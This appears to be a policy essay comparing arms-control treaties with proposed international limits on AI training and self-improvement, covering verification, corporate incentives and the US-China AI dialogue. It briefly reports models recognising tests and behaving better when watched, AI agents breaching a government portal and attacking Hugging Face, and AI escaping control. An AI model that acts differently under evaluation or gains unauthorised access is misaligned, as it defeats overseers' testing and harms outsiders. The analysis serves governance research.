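The agreement also included a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring UN sanctions. A party could complain to the Security Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the return of the old sanctions on Iran, as they could have blocked new ones.

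These mechanisms guarded against Iranian cheating but gave Iran much less protection if another party left. The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed the limits in stages. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the deal's limit of 3.67% and closer to the roughly 90% typical of weapons. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

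Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback that August, and the UN sanctions returned in late September. Iran, Russia and China rejected this as invalid. The power to use snapback was due to expire on 18 October, which gave the three governments a reason to act before then. An expiry date can make a country more willing to sign an agreement, but it can also force a confrontation as the date approaches.

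### The Washington Naval Treaty

The naval treaty of February 1922 limited battleships, and the limit held, but the competition moved elsewhere. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, many still under construction, if Britain and Japan would scrap ships too. The treaty capped battleship fleets at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The five powers also mostly stopped building battleships for ten years. They needed no inspectors because battleships took years to build in public dockyards, where nobody could hide them.

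The treaty also limited the total tonnage of aircraft carriers. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, and navies began building them right up to the maximum size. Japan also designed a small aircraft carrier, the *Ryūjō*, to fall below the 10,000 tons at which the treaty counted a ship as a carrier.

A conference in 1927 failed to limit cruisers because Britain and the United States could not agree on how many each needed. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan, and extended the carrier limits to small carriers. By then, each navy had new ships and plans that it wanted to keep. Japan, which resented its lower ratio, gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal in December 1934, and the Washington treaty ended on 31 December 1936. It had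 prevented a race in battleships for more than a decade.

### Patterns in the cases

Governments agreed most quickly when they limited things they could already watch, such as battleships in 1922 and atmospheric tests in 1963. They then built more large cruisers and carried out more underground tests, which the agreements had left out. A narrow limit therefore seems to work best when the parties return soon to what it omits.

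Restraint can last for years without a binding treaty. The superpowers observed the 150-kiloton limit on tests for 14 years before it became law, and most nuclear powers have not tested since the 1990s. But the testing moratorium collapsed in 1961 with two days' warning, and unanswered accusations of cheating damaged the 150-kiloton limit even though both sides may have kept to it. Shared data and a notice period would have helped in both cases, and neither requires a complete inspection system.

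Staged exchanges failed for different reasons. The talks with North Korea broke down over a step whose place in the sequence the parties had left vague. The Iran agreement specified the order well and its first exchange succeeded, but the United States withdrew after a change of government. Better sequencing can reduce the risk that a partner cheats, but it does little to keep a partner in an agreement it no longer wants.

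Fewer than a dozen cases, most involving the same two superpowers, can't prove any of these patterns. Bidgood and Revill give the same warning about their three cases. The effect of political relations is the hardest to separate out. When relations improved, as in 1963 and 1991, governments found it easier to make concessions, trust the other side's promises and accept weaker checks, so a well-ordered agreement may have succeeded mainly because relations had improved.

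## Which parts of the arms-control comparison hold for AI?

Arms control is a fairly good guide to limits on large training runs, because these need chips and electricity that other countries can detect, but a poor guide to limits on how fast AI improves itself, since most of that work happens out of sight inside companies. The comparison is also weaker because AI companies have customers and investors to satisfy, AI has far more peaceful uses than missiles, and a limit can go out of date within months. Agreement is easier for AI in one respect, because an AI system that escapes control could harm the country that built it as well as its rivals.

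### Missiles and the value of a lead

In his September essay, Amodei compares a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while "preserving each country's deterrent". In the passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he argues that slowing AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would likewise give up "relatively little strategic advantage" and could make it much safer. His model is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the first American and Soviet limits on long-range missiles in 1972.

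The comparison assumes that, beyond some number, more missiles add little security. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 90% of them. The 100 that survive are enough to devastate the attacker. If both sides cut their missiles to 500, 50 would survive, which is still enough, so each side would lose almost no security.

Nobody has identified such a level for AI, and there may not be one. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers would fear for their survival if a rival alone built superintelligence. They expect countries to prevent this with cyberattacks on data centres or even military strikes. If the forecast is right, the country in second place would have no equivalent of a surviving missile force to protect it.

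In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts that a marginal advantage on a frontier model would lead to military domination, since manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If he is right, a country gives up little by slowing down. But Amodei can't easily make this argument, because he considers a Chinese lead a grave danger.

A better defence is that Amodei is comparing speeds, and two countries can both slow down without changing the gap between them. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both countries' capabilities double every four months. The leader is then 1.5 doublings ahead, or 2.8 times as capable. The table shows its advantage a year later.

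| Leader's doubling time | Laggard's doubling time | Leader's advantage after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 2.8 times |
| 8 months | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| 8 months | 6 months | 2.0 times |
| 8 months | 4 months | None |

Amodei is right about the second row. The leader keeps its whole advantage, and the laggard needs 12 months instead of six to reach the leader's current level. But an equal slowdown also keeps the laggard behind, whereas the superpowers were roughly equal when they agreed on the first SALT limits. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal.

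An agreement like the one in the third row, which lets China partly catch up, might be easier to reach. It would conflict with Amodei's aim, quoted by TechRadar, of keeping the democracies' lead "as large as possible". He can reasonably say that little is lost in a slowdown if both sides slow equally, but getting China to agree may require giving up part of the lead he wants to keep.

### What one country could check in another

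Aditya Sinha's New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes the strongest objection to the SALT comparison, which is that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement the way a satellite can count missiles. From outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same as one where a model is answering users' questions. Software is also easy to copy, and a frontier model's weights would fit on a few storage drives.

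The first SALT agreement capped missile launchers but not warheads, so both sides fitted several warheads to each missile. Better algorithms would weaken a cap on AI chips in a similar way, because developers could get more capability from each chip.

Large training runs are nevertheless hard to hide at present. Matching one of today's largest runs within six months would take about 160,000 H100 chips, by the rough calculation used earlier for MIRI's proposed halt. With cooling and other equipment, each chip draws more than a kilowatt, so together they would need at least 160 megawatts, as much as a small city. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, judges that countries can probably see each other's AI projects well as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change.

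*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several ways to find undeclared chips and monitor declared ones. The table combines these methods with others from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

| Method | What it could reveal | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite, aerial and infrared images | Large hidden data centres | Existing technology, and no consent |
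| Suppliers' public statements and private records | Orders for the specialised parts a data centre needs besides chips | Suppliers willing or obliged to disclose them |
| Inspections and checks of building designs | Hidden rooms and undeclared chips | Consent, and an inspectorate that doesn't yet exist |
| Custody records for chips | Where each chip went | Tracking that starts before the chip is sold |
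| Cameras in data centres | Theft of chips, or tampering with them or with monitoring equipment | Consent, and trust in the cameras |
| Whistleblowers and interviews with staff | Secret projects of any size | Protection for the people who talk |
| AI systems that review code | Rule-breaking software, without leaking the rest | Further development |

Governments could start with the first two rows now. The International Atomic Energy Agency already checks building designs, so similar checks for AI would need new inspectors more than new science. The hardest technical task is to confirm what chips are used for without exposing trade or military secrets.

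Distributed training makes the first row less useful. If a developer split those 160,000 chips among 100 sites, each site would need about two megawatts, which wouldn't stand out at a factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that custody records and whistleblowers could still work, since neither depends on site size.

Better algorithms weaken most of the methods of checking compliance. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could repeat today's largest training run with about 53,000 chips after one year and 6,000 after three. An agreement based on finding large data centres would therefore work best in its early years, and governments would have to use that time to develop the other checks.

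Verification also changes how the possible agreements compare. According to the Los Angeles Times, Amodei lists four levels of global agreement, from most to least feasible.

| Amodei's level | What another country would have to check | How hard that is |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A ban on narrow, dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Secret uses of a model | Very hard |
| 2. Testing models before release | The tests, and the released model | Moderately hard |
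| 3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | How companies use unreleased models in their research | Very hard without inspectors inside the companies |
| 4. Full pacing, or even a pause | At least the large training runs | Moderately hard now, and harder as algorithms improve |

First-level agreements are easy to sign because countries give up so little, but signing one is weak evidence that a country will comply. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty and then broke it. At the second level, safety testers face a problem that missile inspectors never had, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that testers found OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested.

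Amodei compares the third level with SALT, but the comparison is weakest there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that secret internal systems are harder to monitor than released ones, and a speed limit mainly concerns internal systems. Governments could limit something easier to count, such as the computing power a company spends on research, but Sinha notes that Amodei concedes limits on inputs may be "gameable". A halt to the largest training runs would require much greater sacrifices and is politically less likely, but outsiders could check it more easily.

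### Companies with investors and customers

In the Cold War, governments owned the missiles they agreed to limit. The most capable AI models in the United States belong to companies, so the US government can promise China only what it can make those companies do. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, makes this point about incident reports in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He says each government would need a domestic system that required its major companies to report serious incidents before it could reliably warn the other of an AI accident.

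A company that keeps a promise to slow down may also lose income. Rodriguez says that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Karpf calls the race for market share and investors' money a recipe for the worst possible outcomes, and notes that Anthropic was preparing for its stock market listing with talk of a $30 trillion market. A government earns no income from its missiles, so giving up missiles under SALT usually saved it money.

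Governments can punish companies far more easily than they can punish each other. A court can fine a company that breaks the law, and a regulator can take away its licence. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggested to the Los Angeles Times that governments could also limit developers' access to the electricity and water that data centres need. No court could force the superpowers to keep an arms-control agreement, and the main penalty for breaking one was that the other side might break it too.

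These penalties depend on a government that wants to use them, and companies can influence that. Sinha writes that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI stopped a proposed self-regulatory body in August with three phone calls to the president. They objected that it would entrench the three leading developers. Companies outside an agreement evidently have some power to stop it.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed outsiders, so OpenAI's customers had no direct reason to leave. This counts against some executives' belief that customers will punish careless developers by abandoning AI agents that misbehave. Legal liability would deal with harm to outsiders better, although it takes effect only after the harm.

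Companies can also leave an agreement in ways that states rarely can. A developer can sell itself to a buyer that never signed, or its researchers can resign and found a new company. An agreement among five developers would need terms for successors and new entrants, while a law would cover them automatically. This is another reason to treat agreements between companies as temporary and to rely on law for lasting commitments.

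### What restraint costs

A country that gives up more capable AI may lose new medicines and economic growth as well as a weapon. The superpowers risked no comparable loss when they limited missiles. Amodei, who proposes the slowdown, also believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

But this cost is easy to overstate. Rodriguez points out that developers could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could keep using the existing ones, whose benefits are still mostly untapped. A slowdown loses only the benefits the next model would have added during the delay. If a new model would add $200 billion a year in benefits, a 90-day delay would lose about $50 billion. That is a lot, and it would grow if every later model were delayed too, but it is much less than the total value of AI.

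Commercial use also makes an agreement harder to monitor, because the same chips can train a new model or serve customers with an old one. A government can't prove its restraint by closing data centres that businesses and hospitals rely on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends that countries keep AI data centres apart from sensitive military sites and from other computing.

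Other countries would have their own objections. Sinha notes that every measure meant to slow China would also affect India, which he places third in AI. The nuclear powers partly answered this kind of complaint by sharing civilian technology with states that gave up the bomb. An AI agreement would probably need a similar offer, such as access to advanced models for countries that agree not to train their own.

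Civil aviation may be a better comparison for the commercial side of AI. Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested to the Los Angeles Times that people judge AI companies as they judge airlines, which succeed by being on time and not crashing. Aviation rules ground unsafe aircraft without requiring airlines to stop flying. This comparison fits pre-release testing better than AI self-improvement, which may become dangerous before there is a product to inspect.

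### Limits that go out of date

Negotiators took two and a half years to reach the first SALT agreement, from November 1969 to May 1972. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 180-fold in that time (2^7.5). In June 2026, Amodei wrote that models had gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Negotiators who started in 2022 would have had little idea what they needed to limit.

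A fixed limit on computing power weakens as algorithms improve. The table shows how much more a developer could achieve within the same limit just before governments revised it, assuming that algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

| Time between revisions | Increase in what the limit allows |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 3 times |
| 2.5 years, the length of the first SALT talks | 16 times |
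| 5 years | 243 times |

Yearly revisions would keep the slippage modest, but each one would give both countries a chance to block the change or demand something in return. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance that the limit falls by two-thirds every year unless both agree to change it. The limit would then stay effective without further negotiation. If algorithms improved only twofold in a year, though, the limit would in effect tighten by about a third, which is stricter than intended.

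A limit based on capability doesn't have this problem, but it relies on tests that soon become too easy for the best models. A waiting period needs no such test, and its effect grows as developers build each generation faster. A waiting period would therefore need the fewest revisions of the three kinds of limit, though outsiders would still have to check that each company had waited.

In 1963 and 1974, governments finished the texts of nuclear test agreements within weeks, after years of work on what they could detect. In its agenda, MIRI proposes a similar order for AI. Governments would build the technical and legal means of stopping development, which MIRI calls an "Off Switch", before agreeing on whether to use it. This makes sense even for people who think a halt would be a mistake, because the monitoring involved could also support much milder limits.

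### A danger the rivals share

Nuclear weapons gave the superpowers some common interests, since both suffered from fallout and neither wanted an accidental war. Unlike a missile, which has no aims of its own and mostly benefits its owner, a poorly controlled AI system could act against its developer and could cross borders without anyone ordering it to.

The takeover of the internet that Amodei fears could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it would hurt China as well as the United States. Something like it has already happened on a small scale. VOA reports that Australia blamed an OpenAI agent for breaching a government health data portal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* interpreted Anthropic's June report, which warned about models that evade human control, as a call for multilateral arms control.

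The objection is that a shared danger restrains only governments that believe in it. Sinha recounts that President Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" within days of Amodei's September essay. A government may also believe in the danger but think only its rival's systems will escape.

Sinha describes a model of the race, from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which this belief is crucial. The model has two players and four possible outcomes. Both may pause, both may race, or each may want to pause but fear that the other won't. In the fourth, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to overtake it. Sinha thinks Amodei's essay assumes Subversion and tries to prevent it with export controls on chips. In the model, Subversion ends when the laggard expects a catastrophe to harm it more, rather than when it has fewer chips.

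A simple example shows why beliefs matter so much. Suppose the leader has paused, and the laggard thinks sprinting would give it a 40% chance of a lead worth 10 and a 5% chance of a catastrophe that would mean a loss of 50. The expected gain is 4 and the expected loss is 2.5, so it sprints. If it comes to believe that the chance of catastrophe is 15%, the expected loss rises to 7.5 and it does better by pausing. But even if it still believed the chance was 5%, export controls could stop the sprint by cutting its chance of taking the lead to below 25%, so the model's finding may not apply to every race.

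It is still a good reason to share evidence about accidents with China. Sinha complains that Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci likewise recommends stressing what both sides could lose. He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, though he acknowledges that it did not cover political leaders.

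### The US–China channel and Chinese responses to pacing

In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little cooperation on AI followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. After Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent wanted the dialogue to help keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". That aim has a precedent in nuclear arms control, since even rival states can share an interest in keeping a weapon from terrorists.

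The two governments announced more after Xi's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ slightly.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
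| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American text does not limit the dialogue to systems far beyond human ability. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but China kept its own term. In these passages, the two countries promise to talk and to set up the channel, but not to slow down.

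The Greek technology site InfoCom notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to share. Experts who spoke to VOA suggested possible uses. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems.

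The two governments could use the channel often for minor intrusions under Triolo's trigger, but under Chan's they might not use it until an accident had done serious damage. They could have technical staff handle the minor intrusions and involve their leaders only in serious accidents.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. When Amodei praised the hotline on 30 November, he cited only the White House's September announcement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks relations between the two countries may not allow much more than September's limited results. He says China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up.

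Chinese reactions to Amodei's plan were mostly hostile. The phrase "Cold War playbook", which Alberto wrongly attributes to Xi, came from the state-run Global Times, which also accused Amodei of trying to exclude China from global AI governance. CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”* reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University linked his position to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese open-source models. The government's own response was milder. The foreign ministry called for an "open, inclusive" approach and an end to "fear-mongering and confrontation". It objected more to Amodei's tone than to limits on AI, and it agreed to the dialogue less than two weeks later.

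Export controls are probably the largest obstacle to going further, because Amodei's plan asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts its access to chips. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua researcher, suggested in May that the two governments discuss chips in separate meetings, which could improve the atmosphere for the AI talks. This could work for an incident channel, since neither country needs more chips to warn the other about an accident. Keeping chips separate would be much harder in talks on pacing, because what each country would give up depends largely on how many chips it has.
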